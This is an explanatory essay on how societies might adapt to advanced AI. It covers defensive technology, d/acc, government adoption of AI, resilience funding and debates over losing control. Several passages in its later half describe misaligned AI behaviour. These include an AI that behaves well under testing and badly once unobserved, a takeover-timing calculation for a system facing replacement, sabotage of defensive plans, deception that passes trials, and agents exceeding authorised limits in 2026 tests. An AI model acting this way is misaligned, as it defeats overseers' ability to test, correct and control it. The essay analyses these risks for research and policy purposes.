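Differential technology development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones to change the order in which they arrive. Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in 2002. Suppose that AI able to design a dangerous virus will arrive in 24 months, and cheap sensors that detect unknown viruses in the air will arrive in 27. If extra funding brings the sensors forward by six months, they will arrive three months before the AI instead of three months after.

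*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes the same point about AI tools. When AI is improving quickly, a few months can decide which of two capabilities comes first. A company or charity can usually speed up a helpful tool on its own, whereas delaying a harmful one often requires agreement among rivals. Speeding up a tool is less useful when it can both protect and endanger people, as with AI that finds flaws in software, because the outcome then depends on who gets the tool first.

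The best-known programme of this kind is d/acc, which Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, introduced in 2023 in *My techno-optimism*. The name is a variation on e/acc, a movement for accelerating technology in general. The "d" stands mainly for "defensive", "decentralized" and "democratic".

Buterin sorts defences into four categories. Physical defence includes solar panels and batteries that keep a town running when the national grid fails. Bio defence includes clean indoor air, early detection of outbreaks and vaccines that many countries can make. Cyber defence protects computers. Info defence helps people judge what they read, and is harder because people often disagree about who is misleading people. His favourite example is Community Notes on the social network X, which adds a correction to a post only if people who usually disagree rate the correction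 as helpful.

Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, wants defences that don't rely on a central authority, because the authority may be wrong or may itself become the threat. He thinks the World Health Organization was wrong when it took years to acknowledge that COVID-19 was airborne. He also addresses the criticism he finds most compelling, that strong AI might be only three years away, which would leave too little time to build these defences.

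Besides building defences, he supports making people legally liable for harm done with AI, perhaps including the owners of equipment that an AI system hijacks. If liability proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a permit every week, and the bodies could only authorise all the machines together. Such a pause is a capability-modifying intervention. So even the leading advocate of accelerating defence doubts that it would be enough if powerful AI came soon.

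### Buterin's dispute with *AI 2027*

In the darker of *AI 2027*'s two endings, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 secretly infects almost everyone with engineered diseases in mid-2030 and then triggers them. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) expects slower progress than the scenario does, but sets that disagreement aside. He objects that the attacker gains extraordinary powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though medicine in the scenario has cured cancer by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

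Buterin roughly estimates that better air quality might cut transmission of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warning of infection by 3, and stronger immune defences by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population with no immunity, so an 18-fold cut would leave at most about one new infection per case. However, his range for the total reduction is 10-fold to 20-fold, and measles would still spread at the low end. The factors are guesses, and most buildings would need the equipment before the attack.

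Buterin makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. He expects computer security to strongly favour defenders once developers can use AI to find every serious flaw before they release a program. People facing a very persuasive AI would have a slightly weaker AI of their own to point out its tricks. If these measures made an attack likely to fail at least in part, an AI that already had a strong position might not risk it, though he doesn't expect them to make a war with a hostile AI safe.

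In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), the scenario's lead author, agreed with Buterin that real events would probably be messier than the scenario and that slower progress would leave more room for defence. He also shares Buterin's worry about relying on a single dominant AI, but doubts that defenders would have a second-strongest AI they could trust. In the scenario, the leading companies have absorbed or defeated most of their rivals by then, and nobody has learned to make AI loyal to anyone.

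Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. At least one of them would still need an aligned AI, but he expects the extra work of aligning it to put that company more than three months behind. He thinks a six-month lead would probably be too large to resist.

Buterin explained on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours why a lead in AI can become more dangerous. The ratio between the leader's and follower's capabilities stays constant if both improve at the same steady exponential rate, but grows if that rate rises. AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, is doubling every 3.6 months, so an AI with a six-month lead can complete tasks about three times as long as its follower can. If the horizon doubled every month, the same lead would mean tasks 64 times as long.

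In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, Tom Davidson objected that an attacking AI would also need years to build factories and robots, so defenders who were six months behind might still have time. He also suggested testing for sabotage by having human experts and the AI separately list the most promising defensive projects. A good idea missing from the AI's list would be a warning. Kokotajlo replied that employees who trusted their AI would explain the omission away.

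Buterin's argument is more convincing when the attackers are human, such as terrorists using a model months behind the one defenders have, than when the most capable AI is itself the attacker. In that case, defenders need a rival system that is both trustworthy and nearly as capable. Open-weight models are only months behind the best public closed ones, so capability is spread fairly widely for now, but a model can be close to the frontier and still be untrustworthy.

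Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, asked why, if progress brings defences along with dangers, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-encouraged delusions before those delusions appeared. One missing product proves little, but it shows that even when a defence is technically feasible, people may not pay for it or build it in time.

### Which steps can AI shorten?

AI helps most with steps that consist of reading, writing and calculating. It can search hospital records for unusual clusters of illness, draft a software fix, check a proposed law against existing ones and suggest vaccine designs. It helps much less with steps that require waiting for something to happen outside a computer.

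Suppose a government needs 24 months to respond to a new threat, 12 for analysis and 12 for approval. If AI makes the analysis ten times faster, the response takes 1.2 + 12 = 13.2 months, which is only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the analysis were instantaneous, approval would still take 12 months. The last column of the table shows how much AI's time horizon would grow before the response was ready if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months.

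| | Analysis | Approval | Total | Growth in AI's horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No help from AI | 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 100 times |
| Analysis ten times faster | 1.2 months | 12 months | 13.2 months | 13 times |
| Approval halved, no help from AI | 12 months | 6 months | 18 months | 32 times |
| Analysis ten times faster and approval halved | 1.2 months | 6 months | 7.2 months | 4 times |
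| Analysis ten times faster, approval in advance | 1.2 months | None | 1.2 months | 1.3 times |

This help matters more than 10.8 months might suggest. When AI's horizon doubled every seven months, it would have grown about 11-fold during a 24-month response. Faster analysis brings the growth during a response almost back down to that level, even though AI now advances faster. It could not offset another such acceleration, because if the doubling time halved again, to 1.8 months, the horizon would grow about 100-fold during the 12 months of approval alone.

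Approving measures in advance becomes much more valuable once analysis is fast. It would cut the response time from 24 months to 12 without AI, and from 13.2 months to 1.2 with it. American stock exchanges already pause trading under rules approved in advance. But officials can only do this for threats that somebody has foreseen.

Approval is slow for several reasons, and AI affects them differently. One reason is the wait for evidence. Pfizer's main COVID-19 vaccine trial enrolled about 43,000 volunteers, and researchers did their final analysis once 170 of them had caught the disease. Better software might have found places where infections were rising, but it could not have made volunteers fall ill sooner. Regulators can sometimes decide that they need less new evidence. They let manufacturers update flu vaccines for new strains each year without repeating large trials because the method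 has a long record, which an entirely new kind of vaccine lacks.

Construction depends on materials and labour. In the mid-2020s, electricity companies often waited two years or more for a large transformer, so a better plan for protecting the grid could still sit unused for lack of parts. Robots might eventually speed up both manufacturing and building, once enough of them have been built.

Legislation and public trust depend on people changing their minds. AI can draft a bill overnight, but legislators still have to bargain over who pays. AI can also slow decisions down. The US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules in 2017, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Language models make convincing fakes easier to write. Even honest use can cause delays. If an agency uses AI to analyse ten proposals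 in the time it once took to analyse one, it may send them all to a committee that meets no more often than before.

### Tools for forecasting, negotiation and public debate

Forethought suggests using AI to forecast new technologies and their consequences, check facts or help rival groups reach agreements. In a negotiation, for example, each side could confidentially tell a program what it would accept. The program would search for a deal that both preferred to no deal, without revealing either side's position. AI could also inspect a rival's data centre to verify a treaty and report only whether the rival was complying, though both governments would have to trust the AI.

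Some evidence suggests that AI can help people find common ground. In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers reported in Science on a system that read people's opinions on a political question, drafted a statement for the group and revised it after criticism. In tests with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. This advantage is modest, and endorsing a statement is much easier than giving up money or weapons.

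Community Notes is a simple way to combine AI's speed with human consent. X began letting AI programs draft notes in 2025, but human users still decide which ones appear. AI can therefore reduce the time it takes to write a note, but not the time people need to rate it and reach agreement.

Forethought recommends developing such tools sooner by collecting the data they need, creating tests of how well they work, and persuading AI companies to set aside computing power for them. It suggests that perhaps 30% of people working to prevent existential catastrophes should already be doing this. It also warns that these tools could help a small group coordinate to seize and keep power, and that a tool that makes promises binding could also make threats binding.

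### Why governments are slow to use AI

Governments can't use AI to respond faster if they haven't adopted it. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, a paper for Forethought, Vaintrob (2025) found that private-sector job listings in the United States were four times as likely to involve AI as public-sector ones. Vaintrob attributes the gap to a shortage of technical staff, old computer systems, complicated purchasing rules and weak rewards for officials who try something new. The gap could grow even if agencies' delay in adopting AI stays the same, because AI will improve more during that delay as progress speeds up.

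Vaintrob worries as much about rushed adoption as about slow adoption. An agency that adopts AI gradually can test it and train people to supervise it. One that waits until a crisis may buy whatever is available without testing it, when the systems are more powerful and fewer companies sell them. The paper therefore recommends that the government simplify purchasing and pay technical staff more now, and form teams of outside experts who could join it in an emergency. Those experts would be much more useful if the government arranged their security clearances and access to its systems beforehand.

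More recent figures show rapid growth from a low base. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses of AI across 41 federal agencies in 2025, five times the number in 2023, though part of the rise reflects clearer reporting rules. Of the uses whose stage is known, nearly 60% were pilots or at an earlier stage. Federal budget planning starts about 18 months before the financial year, so agencies have to guess what tools they will want. At the current pace, AI's time horizon would grow about 32-fold over that period.

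Agencies are also neglecting some of their own precautions. High-impact uses of AI are those that form the main basis for important decisions. Among those already in operation, more than 85% lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing the risks. These gaps make it harder to tell whether the systems are safe, though they don't prove that the systems are unsafe.

### Who is paying for resilience?

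The largest pledge comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. It has committed $25 billion to AI resilience and curing diseases, but gave no timetable when it made its first grants, according to Newsday. In March 2026 the foundation said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year across those two causes, jobs and community programmes.

In *Resilience in the age of AI*, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba writes that the company's early team thought a good outcome depended primarily on technical alignment, but that the foundation now considers alignment only one part of the problem. Its resilience programme starts with four areas: biological defence, cybersecurity for organisations that can't afford enough of it, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. When he wrote, the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience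 grants.

OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 non-profits in October, but that money supports community services, the arts and local journalism rather than resilience. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that the company will separately offer AI tools, training and technical help, starting with operators of essential services in the United States. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, funds work on a much smaller scale. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects, including some on biological threats.

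| Funder | Amount | Purpose | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | Curing diseases and AI resilience | Pledged |
| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion | Four programmes, including resilience | Planned for the year from March 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | More than $130 million | AI resilience | Being finalised in 2026 |
| OpenAI | $1 billion | Cyberdefence | Committed in September 2026 |
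| AI Safety Fund | More than $5 million | AI safety and security research | Granted |

The $130 million in finalised grants is about half a percent of the $25 billion pledge, and some of it may not have been paid yet. The foundation could afford more. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) relays a New York Times report on its assets, though most of them are a stake in OpenAI that the foundation can't spend without selling shares. A new programme also needs time to find good projects. Even so, the danger may arrive quickly, and slow funding would then be of limited use.

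### Who checks the tools, and who owns them?

A reader of *The AI Adoption Gap* objected on the Effective Altruism Forum that it should say more about the danger of making governments depend on AI. That danger is greater when people can't check the AI's work. They can test a software repair before installing it, compare a forecast with what happens, and try a vaccine on volunteers. But if a country signs a treaty on an AI's advice, nobody can test the advice in the same way, because they can't observe what would have happened if the country had refused.

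The steps that AI can't shorten are often the ones that would catch its mistakes. A clinical trial exposes a bad vaccine whether a person or a machine designed it, and a public hearing can reveal an error in an official analysis. Halving the approval time is therefore a clear gain if papers were just waiting on a desk, but much riskier if someone was using the time to look for problems. When many defenders share a popular model, one undetected fault could weaken thousands of them at once. Growing reliance on AI decisions might also make people less able to notice such faults.

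The strongest tools may go to those already in power. Vaintrob reports that the US Department of Defense accounts for 70 to 90% of federal AI contracts. Brookings counted 3,600 federal uses of AI, of which 11 small agencies together had only 60. An AI company that supplies the government could also use its position to avoid oversight, especially if the officials meant to oversee it rely on its products.

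Buterin would spread capable tools widely, partly through open models and public computing projects. This helps a small town defend itself, but it can also help criminals attack the town. Spreading tools is therefore safest when they are useful mainly for protection, like air filters, and riskier when attackers can use them too, like programs that find software flaws.

AI companies may also steer the response towards measures that don't restrict their own business. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth rises and falls with the value of OpenAI, which gives it a reason to prefer resilience projects over limits on what the company may build. Its programme does include independent testing of models, but testers who hope for another grant may hesitate to publish results that OpenAI dislikes. This conflict of interest matters less for physical defences such as masks, which work equally well whoever pays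 for them. OpenAI's cyberdefence offer falls in between, because it could protect a water company and also make it a long-term customer.

Zaremba cites Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products, as a model of how societies made electricity safe. Insurers funded its early work in the 1890s because they lost money whenever bad wiring burned down a building, so they gained when it found faults. An AI resilience fund could copy this by getting its money from insurers, or from a levy on AI companies, with an independent board deciding how to spend the levy.

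## Can a society adapt to AI that slips from human control?

Insurers could learn about electrical safety from tests because bad wiring overheats whether or not an inspector is watching. A capable AI system, however, might behave well in every test and badly once nobody could stop it, when it would be too late to apply the lesson. A society could also lose control slowly, without any AI system turning against people, if its companies and governments adapted to AI so thoroughly that they no longer needed people. Both possibilities are reasons not to put adaptation first, even where institutions react quickly.

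### Only one attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. In 2022, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, Yudkowsky announced that the new strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the non-profit he co-founded, was "death with dignity" (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

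In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people could not learn from the mistake because developers can safely experiment only on systems too weak to kill everyone. The system that matters is strong enough to do so and, unlike the weaker ones, can see a real chance of taking over. They compare this to testing a colleague, Bob, as mock dictator of a town before making him dictator of a country. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

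Developers could try to trick a weak system into believing that it could take over. But a system that can be fooled by fake weapons differs from one capable enough to build real weapons. To predict the more capable system's behavior from the weak one's, developers would need a theory of how AI systems change as they become more capable, and they could not fully test that theory without risking a real takeover.

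In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky gives the example of Viking 1, a probe that landed on Mars in the 1970s. Its engineers knew that nobody could repair it in person, so they built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. Societal adaptation has the same weakness, because it relies on institutions to correct mistakes and stops working if a mistake destroys those institutions.

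If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the outcome depends mostly on whether the first superintelligence is aligned, and adaptations such as better hospital backups would make little difference. They want governments to stop the development of ever more capable AI, a capability-modifying intervention, rather than rely on getting alignment right the first time. Whether governments could agree to stop depends on institutions, so even on this view the outcome would not depend on the technology alone.

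### How much can people learn from weaker systems?

In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, one reader accepts that there will be a first critical attempt but argues that experiments on weaker systems can still prepare people for it. The reader thinks the essay does little to settle how much of that learning carries over. Yudkowsky grants that earlier experience helps, but NASA had experience from previous probes when it built the Mars Observer and still lost contact with it in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit.

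Space probes are good evidence that projects with a single attempt are hard, but they don't show that the attempt to keep AI under human control will fail. Viking 1 landed safely and worked for six years. Yudkowsky answers that NASA understood the physics of space far better than anyone understands what happens inside an AI system.

A failed takeover might give people a warning. *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that a system with only a 10% chance of success might try anyway if it expected more capable systems to replace it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose waiting a year would raise the system's chance of success to 90%. If it had a 10% chance of still being in use by then, waiting would give it a 9% chance overall, so it would do better to act now. If it had a 50% chance of still being in use, waiting would give it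 a 45% chance overall, so it would do better to wait. Developers who replace their models often may therefore be more likely to get a warning. But the essay adds that a system almost certain to succeed would still be in a situation that an earlier failure had not tested.

Some people hope that several superintelligent systems would keep one another in check, much as Vitalik Buterin hopes that defenders will have a strong AI of their own. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would get only one attempt at this arrangement too. Yudkowsky also expects that such systems could make a deal with one another that leaves people out.

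### Why Toner leaves this risk out

Helen Toner says the strategy of adaptation buffers does not cover AI takeover. She writes that new technologies have long put powerful tools in the wrong hands, and that people have usually adapted over time. But people have no experience with machines smarter than themselves, so she feels "much less sanguine" about adapting to those.

The buffer would also measure the wrong period, because it ends when a capability becomes widely available, and a misaligned system could be dangerous while a single company had the only copy. For this risk, Toner is more interested in policies aimed at the most advanced models, such as chip controls. Features built into the chips might also one day help the United States and China verify an agreement.

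### "Intelligence isn't power"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that capability does not turn into power by itself, and they dispute the picture of a superintelligence that people must keep in a box. In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they point out that people today can alter the planet's climate although their brains differ little from those of their distant ancestors. The difference comes from knowledge and tools, which now include AI. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare an AI system with people who are using AI, and they expect the system to have no meaningful advantage in most areas that matter. Narayanan made the case to a wider audience in *Intelligence Isn't Power*, an October 2026 episode of The Ezra Klein Show.

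Narayanan and Kapoor also think the debate about control focuses too much on two extremes: aligning the model and leaving safety decisions to it, or having a person approve every action. They expect the second to end with people approving everything automatically or with a less safe competitor winning. There are many ordinary methods between these extremes. Auditors can check a system before and during its use. Engineers can set up monitoring that alerts a person only when something looks wrong, make actions reversible, and have a simpler, more reliable AI system oversee a more capable one. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such work to make up a growing share of people's jobs.

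A system would also have to show that it behaves reliably before people gave it more access. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will shut it down long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. A deceptive system might pass such trials, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, since developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI to look for signs of deception.

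They don't claim that the risk is zero. They compare it to asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032 until further measurements resolved the question. They argue that catastrophic misalignment is similarly "speculative" because research could show that the true risk is zero. But research could also show the opposite, and a misaligned AI, unlike an asteroid, might behave differently when it is being studied.

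Trusting an AI with more power in stages works well if it takes orders too literally, because it will fail early, but much less well if it understands the stages. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they are fit to handle a billion. The AI Futures Project disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor for another reason. It expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and become so capable that their judgements about what it can't do will be irrelevant.

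Their reply is still a good answer to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent program automatically gains power. But it depends on people continuing to restrict what AI systems can access. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, and armed forces may deliberately give AI systems power.

Evidence from existing models can support either side. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in 2025 that leading models had already shown some deceptive behaviour, but pointed out that developers routinely test for it. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that such tests find only deception that a model fails to hide, and only in models too weak to take over.

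AI agents from several companies exceeded their authorised limits during tests in 2026, which suggests that developers may not reliably know what their systems can access. But people noticed and investigated afterwards, so these were failures that a society can survive and learn from.

### How people could lose control without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control without a jump in AI capability or a hostile AI. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to function. The effect of this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen these systems without it.

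Consumer spending accounts for about 70% of American GDP, and pay for work has made up about 60% of it for more than a century. A person can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because the buyer earns wages too. If AI did the work more cheaply, firms that kept close human oversight would lose business to firms that didn't. Young people would stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, giving employers even more reason to use AI. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete. If they are right, rising wages in 2026 don't rule out a later collapse.

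States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Governments that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and often have less need to listen to them. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies could be in a similar position. It could also automate its police and army, whose human members can currently refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

Cultures depend on people to pass them on. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, which limits how much harm it can do. AI systems that write, recommend and spread ideas could remove this limit by keeping harmful ideologies going.

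Kulveit and colleagues expect each change to speed up the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying and advertising, and the resulting laws and attitudes make it easier to replace more workers. Remedies can have side effects. If a government taxes AI profits and gives everybody an income, people become more dependent on a state that needs them less than before.

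People might not notice that they are losing control, because they could be getting richer. Suppose people begin with all of an economy's income, and their income then grows by 5% a year while the whole economy grows by 20% a year. After 20 years they would be about 2.7 times as rich as before but would receive only about 7% of the income. The rest would go to activities that AI systems direct. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment is worse, because AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and some people can no longer afford necessities.

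The speed at which institutions change is therefore the wrong measure of success. A tax office that automates in one year instead of ten can sooner do without employees who might object to an unlawful order. Under Bernardi and colleagues' definition, the automation counts as adaptation only if it reduces harm to people, but the office would get top marks in a ranking of governments' use of AI whether or not it did.

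Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many important decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of some of them, taxing AI revenue, and giving people AI representatives to argue for their interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs, the more firms and countries will want to evade it. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the loss of human control.

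### Would people let this happen?

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives the most detailed criticism. He agrees that wages may disappear, but points out that people would still own the companies and machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners, and if they earn something, governments can tax it. He expects power to become concentrated among a few people, which he considers a serious danger, but he does not expect humans to lose it altogether. A comment on the LessWrong version of *Gradual Disempowerment* makes a similar prediction. Davidson guesses that complete disempowerment despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

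Jan Kulveit replied in the comments that owning something on paper is not the same as controlling it. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much it collects or how the government spends it. Property rights also exist only as long as a state enforces them. Davidson answered that this is already true. Another commenter, writing on Kulveit's behalf, added that most Americans and Canadians then had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

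The two predictions may not differ much for someone who owns no shares. Either way, that person has no work to withhold and little influence over those who control the wealth.

Davidson also doubts that the leaders of a few powerful countries and companies would let themselves lose power, since they could ask a truthful AI for a warning and then agree to stop competing. Kulveit thinks this misunderstands large institutions, whose leaders often serve the institution more than they control it. Building AI that follows instructions also doesn't settle whose instructions it should follow. If the American government's AI is loyal to the government as a whole, officials may end up merely approving its decisions. If it is loyal to the president personally, the country becomes a dictatorship.

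The example of the king may support Kulveit's argument less than he thinks. One commenter pointed out that the English king Charles I was executed after defying Parliament, and that later kings gave up their powers partly to avoid the same fate. The commenter thought this history was closer to a violent AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios leave out resistance almost entirely. Their feedback loops all make matters worse, as if people would watch and do nothing. He thinks people will react to what they believe about AI as well as to what it does, just as a rumour can start a run on a sound bank. The expectation of very powerful AI could therefore cause upheaval before such AI exists, which he calls a social singularity. This upheaval could interrupt the drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe,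 but it would not necessarily leave people better off.

Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance but expect it to weaken as states and employers need people less. Much therefore depends on timing, since a strike works only while the employer still needs the workers. Davidson thinks people can safely wait, because a gradual problem becomes easier to understand as it unfolds and better AI will help to solve it. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a follow-up post on the Alignment Forum, lists leaving the problem to future AI among the ways researchers avoid the argument. Waiting is reasonable if people notice they are losing influence while they still have bargaining power, but a growing economy could hide the loss until that power is gone.

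Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about inequality, job losses and the erosion of democracy, but they think these harms are unlikely to be existential. They expect market forces to keep people in control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to make business sense. This argument is plausible while AI makes frequent mistakes, but it gets weaker as mistakes become rarer. They also expect systems that need human approval for every action to lose to less safe competitors. Kulveit and colleagues fear that systems with most other forms of human oversight will lose in the same way.

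### Which measures would still work?

Bernardi and colleagues apply their scheme of avoidance, defence and remedy to a gradual loss of control. In their example, boards, ministries and armies increasingly rely on AI because it seems to make better decisions than people. Eventually nobody can check its decisions without using more AI. Each measure they suggest requires people to keep some ability of their own.

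| Measure | Type | What people must still be able to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep AI out of high-stakes decisions until it has proved trustworthy | Avoidance | Recognise when the proof is good enough |
| Require a person's approval, for example to launch nuclear weapons | Defence | Understand the decision in time and refuse |
| Audit important decisions before acting on them | Defence | Check the work without relying on the same AI |
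| Protect whistleblowers | Defence | Work close enough to the system to see a problem |
| Remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles | Remedy | Switch the system off and do its job some other way |
| Share reports of incidents | Remedy | Survive the incident and recognise it as one |

The avoidance measure, which resembles drug trials, is the least demanding because it comes before anyone depends on the system, and the remedies are the most demanding. Bernardi and colleagues compare removing an AI decision-maker to breaking up a monopoly, but a regulator can remove the AI only if someone else can take over its work. A company that dismissed its last human managers ten years ago may have nobody to put back in charge. Neither remedy would help much against a sudden takeover, because the system would resist and there might be no later incidents to prevent.

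Their list of defences also includes heavy investment in making AI act as people wish even where nobody can supervise it. This is the only defence on the list that doesn't need people to intervene later, but it is alignment research, and fits better among the capability-modifying interventions that Bernardi and colleagues contrast with adaptation.

Some physical and digital defences could also work without anyone intervening at the critical moment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that secure infrastructure would hinder a misaligned system as well as a criminal. Such defences help most against a system of limited ability, which might fail or reveal itself. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect a superintelligence to get around them.

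Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that loss of control now appears as a risk in California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Much less work exists on how to respond once control has been lost, according to Gruetzemacher (2026), who proposes plans for containing and neutralising an AI system that nobody controls, along with stronger infrastructure and institutions. Containment is realistic for a system running on a few known computers, because it depends on people still being able to find the system and shut it down.

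### Should people hand decisions to AI?

People might also give up power to AI deliberately, and there is a serious argument for doing so. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake to keep power from a well-aligned AI that was more competent than people, who are often selfish and badly informed. But a country that gave up power would need to be sure the AI was aligned, and might be unable to take the power back if it had misjudged the AI.

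Kulveit and colleagues worry more that nobody will ever make such a choice, and that AI will take over most tasks one sensible decision at a time. A passenger who distrusts driverless taxis can call a human driver only if some people in the city still drive for a living.
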